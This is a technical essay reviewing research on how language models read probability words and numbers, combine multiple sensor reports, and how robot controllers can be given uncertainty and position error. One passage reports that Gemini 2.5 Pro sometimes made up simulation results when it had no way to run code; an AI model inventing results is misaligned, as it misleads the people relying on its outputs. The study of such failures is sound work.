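*Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) found that GPT-2, an early language model, did no better than guessing at choosing a suitable probability word over an unsuitable one. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024) compared how GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people interpreted 17 probability words, and found that the older model, GPT-3.5, was closer to the human readings.

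Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models, from small open ones such as Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on eleven expressions of probability. Three were negative ("unlikely", "very unlikely" and "improbable"), four were positive ("likely", "very likely", "probable" and "almost certain"), and the other four were "impossible", "possible", "even chance" and "certain". Each prompt contained one expression and asked for the event's probability as a whole number from 0 to 100. They sent every prompt ten times and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's human averages.

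The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and agreed with people almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most from people on "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people put at 37.

They also read most of the other expressions as somewhat more probable than people do. The shift is easiest to see in pairs of opposites, which should add up to 100. People's average readings of "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96, so the models read these two words about 5 points higher on average. The same calculation gives a shift of almost 4 points for "improbable" and "probable", and just over 1 point for "very unlikely" and "very likely". There is weak evidence that the shift is slightly larger for negative words.

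Misreading a probability by a few percentage points will seldom matter, but the effect of an overestimate depends on how the software phrases the message. A controller will be a little too careful if it slightly overestimates the chance of a person after reading "a person is unlikely", and a little too bold if it overestimates the chance of a clear doorway after reading "the doorway is likely clear".

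In another version of the test, the models had to explain their number. Most models' answers then varied less between attempts, but the upward shift remained, and some small models moved further from the human averages. Explaining also caused strange mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes gave "impossible" a probability of 50% or even 90%. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes estimated how likely the prompt's text was to occur in ordinary writing, and so gave "almost certain" a probability of 1%. Asking a controller to reason about the word therefore does not reliably improve how it interprets the word.

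### From a number to a word and back

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model uses the words consistently. They gave the model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or phrase that describes it. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. The round-trip error is the difference between the two numbers, averaged over 150 trials per model. A model that always answered 50 would have an error of about 25.

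| Model | Average round-trip error, in points | Different numbers it gave back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 4.6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.2 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.7 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 7.1 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.2 | 13 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.6 | 17 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 8.3 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.0 | 15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.8 | 12 |
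| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20.7 | 20 |
| Qwen 14B | 26.3 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 | 8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 | 12 |

When a model can choose from only nine evenly spaced values, its error can't fall below 2.8 points, and this limit accounts for more than half of GPT-5.4's error. The four lowest-ranked models did worse than a model that always answers 50. Mistral 7B's results were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

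If the robot's software picks the word from a fixed table, the language model does only the second half of the round trip, reading the word as a probability. Both halves apply when a vision-language model describes the scene in words and a controller reads the description. The writer and the reader may then be different models, a combination that Petridis and colleagues did not test. Small models did much worse than larger ones from the same family, so a robot that runs a small model on board has more reason to use numbers instead of words.

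### When the model doubts what it reads

These tests presented each expression without context, but an observation message reports something specific, and the model may have its own estimate of how plausible that is.

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) studied whether this opinion affects how models read a speaker's stated certainty. They first showed 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thinks it is. Nobody could check these statements, so the answers depended mainly on which of 14 uncertainty expressions each one used. Most of the ten models read the expressions much as people did. GPT-4's average readings were within 5 points of the human averages, closer than individual people usually came.

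They then used easy trivia statements that a model would recognise as true or false. The models still had to judge how certain the speaker was, so the truth of the statement should have made no difference. But in the six best models, the average answer was 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones. With "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference. A further test on 400 science statements found the same bias in nine of the ten models, with gaps of about 6 to 17 points.

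This matters when a detector reports something implausible, such as a horse in a hospital corridor. A controller with this bias would read "likely" as a lower probability for the horse than for a trolley. That may be reasonable if "likely" describes only what the camera saw, since detectors make mistakes and horses are rare in hospitals. But if the software has already included the prior, the controller is counting it twice. In the quiet corridor from the previous section, where the prior is 1%, the camera's report of a person gave a posterior of 0.14. Applying the prior again would reduce this to about 0.002, and the robot would ignore people in places where they aren't expected.

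There doesn't seem to be a direct replication on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is Nguyen and Salim's *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026). They told ten open-weight models "I believe that X" and then asked "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but the models' accuracy was 28 points lower when X was false. With "I vaguely remember that X", the gap was 50 points. In many of the wrong answers, the model had checked whether X was true instead of answering the question.

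The five largest models handled stated percentages better. When the speaker was between 0% and 80% confident, accuracy was at least 73% for both true and false claims, and usually above 90%. At 100% confidence, accuracy on false claims dropped by 18 to 48 points. Across all ten models, accuracy on false claims at 80% confidence was only 57%, but an instruction not to check the facts raised it to 81.5%. This is a yes-or-no test, so it can't measure how far a model's reading of "80%" shifts. The results suggest that the problem Belem and colleagues found persists, at least in open-weight models, and that instructions can reduce it.

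A robot's designer shouldn't copy that instruction word for word, because a controller that accepts every report can't identify a broken detector. The designer should probably tell the model instead that the stated probability already accounts for how rare the event is.

The way a message names its source may have a similar effect. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short description, a hypothesis about it and one new piece of information, and measured how much the information changed the models' stated probability of the hypothesis. The information began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The test covered 15 combinations of model and settings, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In 13 of them, the "someone said" version moved the probability 2 to 9 points less. In several, the probability also moved in the wrong direction more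 often with that version.

It makes sense for a model to discount hearsay somewhat, though the data don't show by how much. But a fused probability already accounts for the camera's mistakes. A model that reads "The camera thinks a person is there, probability 0.16" might discount the 0.16 again, and it has less reason to if it reads "Probability of a person in the doorway, all sensors combined: 0.16". Nobody appears to have compared these two wordings.

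### When another model chooses the words

If a vision-language model writes the observation message, the meaning of "likely" depends on how that model uses the word. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared human readings of 115 expressions with values fitted to how often a model's answers were right when it used each one. For GPT-4o on science questions, "very likely" had a fitted value of 0.36, while people read it as 0.85. The fitted value for "likely" was lower than the one for "can". These values may be imprecise, but someone who read GPT-4o's "very likely" as 0.85 would have trusted its answers far too much.

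A designer could measure how much confidence a model's uncertainty expressions convey and give the controller a table for converting them to numbers. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, found that such a table may not work for a different task. They estimated the confidence behind each expression by how consistently the model repeated its answer when asked again. For GPT-5, a table made from one set of questions was off by an average of 0.11 on new questions of the same kind and 0.26 on other kinds. All 13 models did worse on a different task. A table fitted to descriptions of kitchens might therefore fail for corridors.

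Longer hedged sentences are also hard to turn into numbers. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate how confident such sentences sounded, from 0 to 100. GPT-5's estimates of these ratings had a mean squared error of 183, or a typical error of about 13.5 points. Tao and colleagues trained a small model on similar human ratings, which cut the typical error to about 7 points at almost no cost. A robot could run a model like this on each description before passing it to the controller. The resulting number would estimate how confident the description sounds to a human reader, not how often the vision-language model is right.

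### The case for each

The main argument for words is that they don't suggest more precision than the sensors have. Models are also familiar with them from training text. The results of Petridis and colleagues support this second point for large models, which are very good at ranking the words by probability and interpreting those at the ends of the scale. But no study has compared how accurately the same models read words and numbers, so it's unclear whether this familiarity gives words any advantage.

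A message such as "0.1604" is falsely precise, but rounding it to 0.16 or giving a range fixes that without replacing the number with words. Words don't fix poor calibration either. If a detector gives a score of 0.9 to objects that are there only 70% of the time, "very likely" is just as misleading as "0.9".

The best argument for numbers is that a designer can compare them with a threshold. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, recommends numbers for this reason when the reader is another automated system, and text when the reader is a person. If the robot should wait whenever the probability that a person is present is above 10%, it should drive at 6% and wait at 16%, but both probabilities are "very unlikely" under Directive 203.

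Some evidence also suggests that models can use numbers. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) had two models debate the answers to test questions. When each model could see the other's calibrated confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, both usually answered more accurately. In one pairing, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on a general knowledge test rose from 77% to 83%. The experiment didn't test confidence expressed in words, so it doesn't show that numbers work better than words.

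A number seems better than a word for a controller. A word discards information that the software already has, and small models in particular may not recover even the rough value. If a message has to use words, the software should choose them from a fixed table and leave out "possible". *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses such a table for models' answers, based on a meta-analysis of how people read 35 expressions.

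### Percentages, opposites and frequencies

Designers who use numbers instead of words must still choose which outcome's probability to state. "Person in doorway: 16%" and "Doorway clear: 84%" give the same information, but models may respond to them differently.

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether to go ahead with 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. Each decision was described in two ways with the same odds, for example as a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of not succeeding. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain. The answer changed with the description in 32% of cases, ranging from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o mini. The most common change was from uncertain, when the model read the chance of success, to no, when it read the chance of failure. Hardly any answers switched between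 yes and no.

In a follow-up with three models, giving both percentages in the prompt reduced answer changes from 34% to 7%, about the same rate as when the models received an identical prompt again. Telling the models to consider both probabilities, without writing them out, only reduced the changes to 23%. So it makes sense to write out both, as in "Person in doorway: 16%. Doorway clear: 84%."

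The effect on a robot could be smaller than these figures suggest. The wording changed the models' risk ratings least when the chance of success was 80%, which is close to the doorway case. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that weaker models shifted their decision thresholds between supposedly equivalent framings, so a stronger model controlling the robot may be less sensitive to wording. But a model that answers consistently can still decide badly. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models hardly changed how readily they answered questions when the penalty for a mistake increased, even though their stated confidence was often informative.

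A probability can also be stated as a frequency, such as "a person was there on 7 of 20 similar passes". The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer recommends frequencies for helping people with problems of this kind. *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (2025) told two chatbots to use his method on a logic puzzle. ChatGPT solved it with both percentages and frequencies, while Gemini reached the right answer through a faulty argument. One puzzle isn't enough to compare the formats.

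No published experiment appears to have given an acting agent the same decision with the probability written in turn as a percentage, a decimal, a frequency and a word. Even a text-only comparison of all four seems to be missing. Frequencies would be worth including in such a test because they also show how much data lies behind an estimate. Written as a decimal, both "7 of 20" and "350 of 1,000" become 0.35, but the standard error is about 11 percentage points for the first and 1.5 for the second.

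## Whether models combine several reports correctly

An observation message can list each sensor's report with its reliability, rather than give a single fused probability, and leave the language model to combine the reports. Some models now do this almost perfectly, but usually only if they can work through the calculation first, and a robot that must react in under a second has little time for that. All the evidence so far comes from text-only tests.

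### A test with an exact answer

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* gives models problems in which the right probability is known. Each problem has a hidden state that is either 1 or 0. For a robot, 1 could mean that somebody is in the doorway. A program generates the problem in three steps:

1. It sets the state to 1 with a prior probability of 25%, 50% or 75%.
2. It gives each of two sources a reading of the state, which is correct with probability a.
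3. Each source sends three reports of its reading. Random errors reverse each report with probability e, independently of the others.

The sources could be two cameras, each with three detectors examining its image. A smear on one lens could mislead all three of that camera's detectors without affecting the other camera.

A single report is right if the reading and the report are both free of error, or if two errors cancel out. Its reliability is therefore

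r = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e,

which the researchers kept at 0.65 in the main test. They varied the dependence, which is the correlation between two reports from the same source being right. At a dependence of 0, a is 1 and e is 0.35, so all six reports err independently. At 1, a is 0.65 and e is 0, so each source just repeats its reading three times. There were two levels in between, 0.3 and 0.6.

The prompt gave the prior and all of these numbers and labelled each report with its source, so a program could calculate the exact posterior for each of the 2,976 problems (744 at each level of dependence).

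### One problem by hand

In the example the researchers print, the prior is 50% and the dependence is 0.3, which makes a = 0.749 and e = 0.199. Source A's three reports are all 1. Source B's are 1, 0 and 1, in that order.

If source A's reading was 1, the probability of three 1s is 0.801³ = 0.514. If it was 0, the probability is 0.199³ = 0.008. Nobody knows which reading it was, so the calculation includes both:

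P(three 1s | state 1) = 0.749 × 0.514 + 0.251 × 0.008 = 0.387

P(three 1s | state 0) = 0.251 × 0.514 + 0.749 × 0.008 = 0.135

The likelihood ratio for source A's three agreeing reports is 0.387 / 0.135 = 2.87. A single report has a ratio of 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86, and three independent reports would have a ratio of 1.86³ = 6.4. On a logarithmic scale, source A's three reports provide as much evidence as about 1.7 independent reports.

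The same calculation for source B gives 1.86, which is what a single report would give. The posterior odds are 1 × 2.87 × 1.86 = 5.3, or a probability of 0.84.

Someone who ignored the shared source would count five reports of 1 and one of 0. The 0 cancels one of the 1s, leaving four, so the odds would be 1.86⁴ = 11.9 and the probability 0.92. Double counting raises the probability from 0.84 to 0.92.

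### Which models double count

The researchers tested four commercial models and two open ones. They estimated from each model's answers how much weight it gave to three agreeing reports from one source, where one independent report has a weight of 1.

| Model | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low reasoning effort | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
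| GPT-6.1 Sol, low reasoning effort | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, thinking disabled | 3.91 | 2.64 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, told not to show reasoning | 4.06 | 2.99 | 2.87 | 3.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B, told not to show reasoning | 4.54 | 3.23 | 3.19 | 5.51 |

Opus and Sol were within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but three of their 5,952 answers. They also gave no extra weight to a report that copied or paraphrased an earlier one.

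Haiku and the two open models double counted, most clearly at a dependence of 1, where the second and third reports contain no new information. Suppose the prior is 50% and both sources report three times that the doorway is clear. The exact probability that it is clear is 78%, but Haiku's weights imply about 97%. A robot that drives whenever the chance of a person is below 10% would drive, although the real chance is 22%. This could easily happen with consecutive frames from one camera, because a person hidden behind a trolley in one frame is usually still hidden in the next.

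Luna made the opposite mistake and gave the reports too little weight. In more than half of its answers, it returned the prior unchanged. In a corridor where people are rare, a controller that did this would still treat the doorway as probably clear after several reports of a person.

### Why "count each source once" can backfire

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. The researchers did this by telling the model to use only the earliest report from each source. In the problem above, both earliest reports are 1, so the rule gives odds of 1.86² = 3.4 and a probability of 0.78.

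This slightly helps a model that had treated all six reports as independent, moving its answer from 0.92 to 0.78 and reducing its error from 0.08 to 0.07. But a model that had correctly answered 0.84 is now wrong by 0.07. If the reports had been fully independent, the right answer would have been 0.92 and the rule would have missed it by 0.15. The order of the reports also matters. If source B's one report of 0 had come first, the rule would have combined one 1 with one 0 and returned 0.50.

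The next table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points, without the instruction and then with it.

| Model | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 → 21 | 1 → 15 | 0 → 11 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 → 21 | 0 → 15 | 0 → 11 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12 → 21 | 14 → 16 | 15 → 11 | 18 → 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 → 25 | 22 → 21 | 21 → 19 | 17 → 16 |

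Opus and Sol followed the instruction in every problem, so their answers had all of the rule's error. At a dependence of 0, their yes-or-no decisions were wrong about 7 percentage points more often as a result. Haiku mostly followed the instruction, which made its answers worse when the reports were nearly independent and much better when they were copies. Luna rarely gave the rule's answer except when it matched the prior. The instruction still moved Luna's answers in roughly the right direction, and at a dependence of 0 the improvement was larger than chance would explain.

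An engineer who tested only whether a controller obeys the instruction would therefore give the highest scores to the two models that the instruction harmed most. The researchers recommend measuring the paired gain instead, which is the model's mean squared error without the instruction minus its error with it, on the same problems. At a dependence of 0, the paired gain was −0.044 for Opus and +0.014 for Luna.

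Estimating the paired gain doesn't require a known posterior. A robot's designer could take recorded passes through doorways, label whether a person was there, and run each pass through both versions of the prompt. Scoring the stated probabilities against the labels estimates the same quantity, but it takes more cases because the outcomes are partly random.

Other simple fixes didn't work much better. A note telling models to avoid both over-counting and under-counting did the commercial models almost no harm but little good. Listing the reports under a heading for each source also made little difference to those models on average. With fully dependent reports, the headings reduced Qwen's typical error from 31 to 25 points but raised Gemma's from 29 to 41. A simple rule, which software can apply as easily as a model can, is to take the majority of each source's three reports. This is better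 than taking the earliest report because the average squared error is less than half as large when the reports are independent, and the result doesn't depend on which report arrives first.

### When the prompt leaves out the numbers

The dependence between a robot's detectors is seldom known as precisely as these prompts stated it. In a follow-up on 998 of the problems, the researchers withheld a, e and the exact dependence. They still gave the prior and the reliability of a single report, but described the correlation only as low, moderate, high or very high.

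Opus now matched the full-information posterior in 319 problems and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 before. The new prompt doesn't give enough information to calculate that posterior. Their weights were still close to the right ones. With "moderate" dependence, Opus treated three agreeing reports as equivalent to 1.86 independent ones and Sol to 1.71, against an exact value of 1.70. For a strong model with time to reason, a rough statement such as "these two detectors use the same camera, so their errors are highly correlated" is probably well worth including.

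Many messages don't state how reliable each report is, so the model has to supply the likelihoods itself. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested models with and without stated likelihoods. In one task, the model had to identify an invented protein from noisy experiments, and the prompt gave all the probabilities, including the prior. In the other, the model had to guess an animal in a game of 20 Questions, without stated likelihoods. The researchers asked the model how likely each answer was for each animal, calculated the posterior from those estimates, and compared that posterior with the model's stated beliefs.

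Without reasoning, all five models did badly at both tasks. After several rounds, they gave the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than an exact Bayesian program did. The newer models often picked the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability.

With reasoning on, the three models that supported it became almost exact on the protein task. They also improved a lot at 20 Questions, but only the best of them, Gemma 4 31B, stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Models that reason therefore seem better at combining stated likelihoods than at staying consistent with likelihoods they have to estimate. A message that lists detection rates is closer to the protein task, whereas "Camera: person. Lidar: no person." leaves the model to estimate those rates, as in 20 Questions.

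An earlier study, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025), tested models without giving them numbers or time to reason. It measured the probability a model assigned to each of two authors as the next words after sentences such as "My favourite author is ...", then added a piece of evidence, such as a liking for social observers, and measured again. By Bayes' rule, how far the odds should move depends on the probability the model assigns to that evidence for a fan of each author.

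The correlation between the expected and the actual shift rose steadily with model size, from 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 in a Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. But the odds moved only 30% to 48% as far as they should have. Imran and colleagues couldn't explain the weak updating, though one possibility they raise is that the evidence phrases were much less probable as text than the authors' names. The models were all text predictors that hadn't been trained as assistants, so the result is therefore weak evidence of how far a current controller would move. The measure also tests only internal consistency, so a model could score perfectly and still badly misjudge how often cameras fail.

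Opus and Sol followed Bayes' rule almost perfectly when they had every number they needed and could reason before answering. Filbry and colleagues write that language models generally violate the rule, but the reasoning models they tested also came close to the exact answer under similar conditions.

They also found that models contradict themselves much more across separate conversations. They looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets, priced at the model's own stated probabilities, that would lose the model money whatever happens. If a model says there is a 30% chance that a doorway is blocked and an 80% chance that it is clear, someone could sell it a bet on each for 1.10 in total. Each bet pays 1 if it wins, and only one can win.

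When each question about future events had its own chat, more than half of the scenarios usually contained such a contradiction. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A robot that makes a fresh call to its model for every decision is effectively using separate chats, so it would be safer for software to store the current probability and include it in each new message.

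### How long the calculation takes

Haiku's result shows that writing out reasoning can matter a lot, even for a model with its thinking mode disabled. In the main test, Haiku could still write text before its answer, and it used 189 tokens (words or parts of words) on average. When the researchers added an instruction not to show any reasoning, the average fell to 15 tokens and the number of exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. The instruction is the obvious cause of the drop in exact answers, though it may not explain all of it, because the second run took place a few days after the first.

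The researchers sent their requests in batches and didn't report response times. We can still estimate these times roughly from the lengths of the answers if we assume that a model generates 100 tokens per second and ignore the time needed to read the prompt and send the reply.

| Model | Average tokens | Time at 100 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 443 | 4.4 seconds |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 189 | 1.9 seconds |
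| GPT-6.1 Sol | 159 | 1.6 seconds |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18 | 0.2 seconds |

At this speed, only Luna would answer within a second, and its answers were the least useful. Sol is the most promising of the other three because it needed only about 160 tokens. Telling it not to show its reasoning barely changed its token count or accuracy, presumably because its reasoning is hidden anyway. On hardware that generates several hundred tokens per second, it might combine six reports correctly within a second. A longer message would probably need more tokens, and the robot would still have to choose an action.

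The open models that Filbry and colleagues tested are much further from this limit. After finding the right posterior, they typically used thousands more tokens rechecking it. On harder problems, where the likelihoods had no simple formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose to run a simulation, but sometimes made up the results when it had no way to run code. With Python, it matched the exact program. This is a good reason to give a slow planning model a code tool, but if a robot has only a second to act, its software should combine the reports before calling the model.

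### A report against the model's own expectation

A controller often has some expectation before a report arrives, from earlier messages or general knowledge. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much of this expectation a model keeps after reading a report. They recorded the probability a model gave each possible answer to an arithmetic problem, then showed it a proposed answer, either as a tool's output or as a sentence from a user, and recorded the probabilities again. They read the probabilities directly at the point where the answer begins, so the results apply to a model that replies without working anything out first, as a fast controller would have to.

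In logarithms, Bayes' rule is a sum:

log posterior odds = w × log prior odds + evidence,

with w equal to 1. A model may trust a calculator completely, but that trust belongs in the evidence term and shouldn't change w. In the nine open models tested, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. It was always lower for tool outputs (0.00 to 0.44) than for a user's sentence (0.30 to 0.85), and observation messages usually reach a controller as tool outputs.

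Suppose w is 0.4 and a doorway is occupied on 90% of passes at noon. The camera detector from the earlier example reports nobody. It misses 20% of people and correctly reports an empty doorway 95% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.20 / 0.95 = 0.21. The correct posterior odds are 9 × 0.21 = 1.9, a probability of 0.65 that somebody is there. With w at 0.4, the prior odds shrink from 9 to 9^0.4 = 2.4, giving a probability of 0.34. The robot would therefore be too bold where people are most common. Underweighting the prior would also make it too cautious in a quiet corridor.

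This may not carry over to a prior stated in the message. Luna gave the stated prior far too much weight. Both results may occur because a model with no room to calculate tends to repeat a number it has just read, which was the prior for Luna and the proposed answer for Kawada and Kellis's models. If so, it is safest to give a fast controller the finished posterior.

The model was most likely to accept a proposed answer that matched a mistake it already tended to make. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time, but comparable wrong answers only 6% of the time. So if a robot uses the same model to describe the camera image and to choose the action, the model may be especially bad at noticing mistakes in its own descriptions. Treating agreement between the two steps as extra evidence would then be another case of double counting, and listing the robot's sensors would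 not reveal it.

Kawada and Kellis also tested pairs of messages. A second message that agreed with the first had less effect than the first, even when it came from a different source, and the models largely ignored an exact repeat. They also gave later messages more weight than earlier ones, although order shouldn't matter when the sources are independent. A designer can at least list the sensors in the same order every time, so that the order in which readings arrive doesn't affect the robot's conclusion.

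### Checking a report and using the result

Models can adopt a faulty report even when it is easy to check. Kawada and Kellis tested twelve models on logic puzzles in which the model has to set variables to true or false so that every condition holds. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only means going through the conditions. When the models were asked to solve a puzzle and shown a proposed solution that broke at least one condition, they adopted the faulty solution 93% to 100% of the time.

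In separate trials, the researchers asked the same models whether these solutions were valid and let them write out their working. Eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90% of the faulty ones. But when they had to solve the puzzle, they adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions they had rejected as checkers. Qwen3 32B adopted all the faulty solutions when solving, although it rejected all of them when checking.

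A rejection rate alone can exaggerate how good a checker is, because a model that calls everything invalid would score 100%. But the models could also judge single conditions, with an accuracy of 67% to 100% in eleven of them when true and false cases were weighted equally. They were better at checking solutions than their use of them suggests. The puzzles may be an extreme case, since a model that rejects the proposal has to find a solution itself, which it often can't do. Still, in tests with physics and biology problems, models adopted 42% to 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected, usually more than 80%.

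Part of the reason may be that the models seldom checked before answering. In the physics and biology tests, ten of the twelve typically used no more than 33 of the 4,096 tokens available for working. Gemma 4 31B was an exception. It adopted 93% of the wrong answers when it had to reply briefly, 45% when it wrote relatively little and 21% when it wrote the most. But more working may not help every model. The researchers could read Llama 3.1 8B's verdict from its internal activity, but strengthening or weakening that signal hardly changed its answer, whereas doing the same in Gemma did change the answer.

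An instruction such as "check whether the sensor report is plausible before acting" may therefore have little effect on a fast controller, even if the model can do the check. A separate call for the check would help only if software then acted on the verdict, for example by removing the rejected report before the controller sees the message. The separate call also takes time. Ten of the twelve models did no better than chance when they had to judge a whole puzzle solution in one word.

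## Stating position error: covariances, ranges and clearances

A robot can be sure that a person is ahead without knowing exactly where they are or whether it can get past them. A Kalman filter gives the error in the person's position as a covariance matrix. Software can convert that matrix into standard deviations, a region that probably contains the person, or the probability that the person is in the robot's way.

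### What the matrix contains

In an invented example, a robot drives in a straight line across a hall. Its software estimates that a person is standing 0.9 metres left of the robot's centre line. The robot needs 0.6 metres on each side of that line, which includes half its own width, half the person's width and a safety gap. If the estimate is exact, the robot has 0.3 metres to spare.

The filter reports this covariance matrix for the person's position, in square metres, with x and y along the axes of the robot's map:

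```
P = | 0.17  0.08 |
    | 0.08  0.17 |
```

The diagonal entries of a covariance are the error variances, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, so the standard deviation along each map axis is √0.17 ≈ 0.41 metres. The 0.08 is the covariance between the two errors. Because it is positive, a person who is further along x than the estimate is probably further along y too, and their possible positions stretch out diagonally.

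For clearance, the robot needs the error across its own path. Suppose the path runs at 45 degrees to the map axes, in the direction in which x and y both increase. If n is a vector of length 1 pointing across the path, the variance in that direction is

nᵀPn = 0.17 − 0.08 = 0.09,

which gives a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. Along the path, the variance is 0.17 + 0.08 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5 metres. *Stochastic Neural Signed Swept Volume for Real-time Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) uses the same formula to find how an obstacle's position error affects its distance from a robot arm. The planner adds the variance of its own distance estimate, takes the square root and multiplies the result by a confidence factor to get a safety margin.

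### From the matrix to a probability

If the error has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the chance that the person is in the robot's space depends on how many standard deviations lie between 0.9 and 0.6 metres:

(0.9 − 0.6) / 0.3 = 1

The chance of intrusion is about 16%, because that is how often a Gaussian quantity is more than one standard deviation below its mean. If the standard deviation across the path were 0.1 metres, the gap would be three standard deviations and the chance about 0.1%. The message "person 0.9 m left of path" would be the same in both cases.

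It's easy to pick the wrong standard deviation. Ignoring the off-diagonal entries would give a standard deviation of 0.41 metres and a chance of 23%. If the robot passed the person at the same estimated distance on a path at right angles to this one, the standard deviation across the path would be 0.5 metres and the chance 27%.

A 95% ellipse shows the error in both directions. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, it extends 2.45 standard deviations from the centre along each axis, which here is 1.22 metres along the path and 0.73 metres across it. The message has to state the percentage, because people draw these ellipses in different sizes. *Hierarchical Planning for Long-Horizon Multi-Target Tracking Under Target Motion Uncertainty* (2025) lays out a search path from an ellipse that extends only one standard deviation, which contains a Gaussian target 39% of the time.

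A controller could also misinterpret an overlap. When a 95% ellipse just touches the robot's space, the chance of intrusion is 0.7%, not 5%, because most positions outside the ellipse are on its other sides.

| Form | Text for the invented example | What the controller still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix | Covariance in map axes, m²: [[0.17, 0.08], [0.08, 0.17]] | The error across the path, then the probability |
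| Standard deviations | 0.9 m left of path, standard deviation 0.3 m across and 0.5 m along | The probability |
| 95% ellipse | Centred 0.9 m left of path, reaching 0.73 m across and 1.22 m along | Whether it overlaps the robot's space, and how much that matters |
| 95% range | Between 0.31 and 1.49 m left of path | How much of the range is too close |
| Probability | 16% chance that the person is in the space the robot needs | Whether 16% is acceptable |

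Another option is to state the average error in the worst cases. The rover planner in *Risk-Aware Kinodynamic Motion Planning Under Uncertainty For Safe Navigation on Planetary Environments* (2026) uses this average to widen each obstacle by a multiple of its standard deviation. For the worst 5% of cases, the multiple is 2.06. In those cases, the person would be on average 0.62 metres closer than estimated, or 0.28 metres from the centre line.

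The calculation also has to include the robot's own position error. If both positions come from a map and their errors are independent, the variances add. A standard deviation of 0.2 metres for the robot raises the combined standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.36 metres and the chance of intrusion to 20%.

### Where the Gaussian assumption fails

The Gaussian assumption fails when there are two separate possible positions, as with the identical corridors mentioned earlier. *Synchronize or Reveal* (Katter, Suilen and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated warehouses whose repeated geometry leaves a robot unsure which of several places it is in. Suppose such a robot sees a person who, depending on where the robot is, stands either 0.2 or 1.6 metres from its planned path. The two distances are equally likely, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The real chance of intrusion is 50%. A single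 Gaussian with the same mean and variance centres on 0.9 metres, where the person almost certainly isn't, and gives a chance of 32%.

The message should list both positions, but software can still add the chances for each into one probability. The planner in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) accepts predictions with several peaks and limits the probability that the robot's footprint meets any obstacle.

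A wrong object match is harder to notice. If the tracker assigns one person's measurement to another person's track, the covariance shrinks as much as it would after a correct match. The software might report a 0.1% chance of intrusion. But if 5% of matches are wrong, and the person is in the way in half of those cases, the real chance is about 2.6%.

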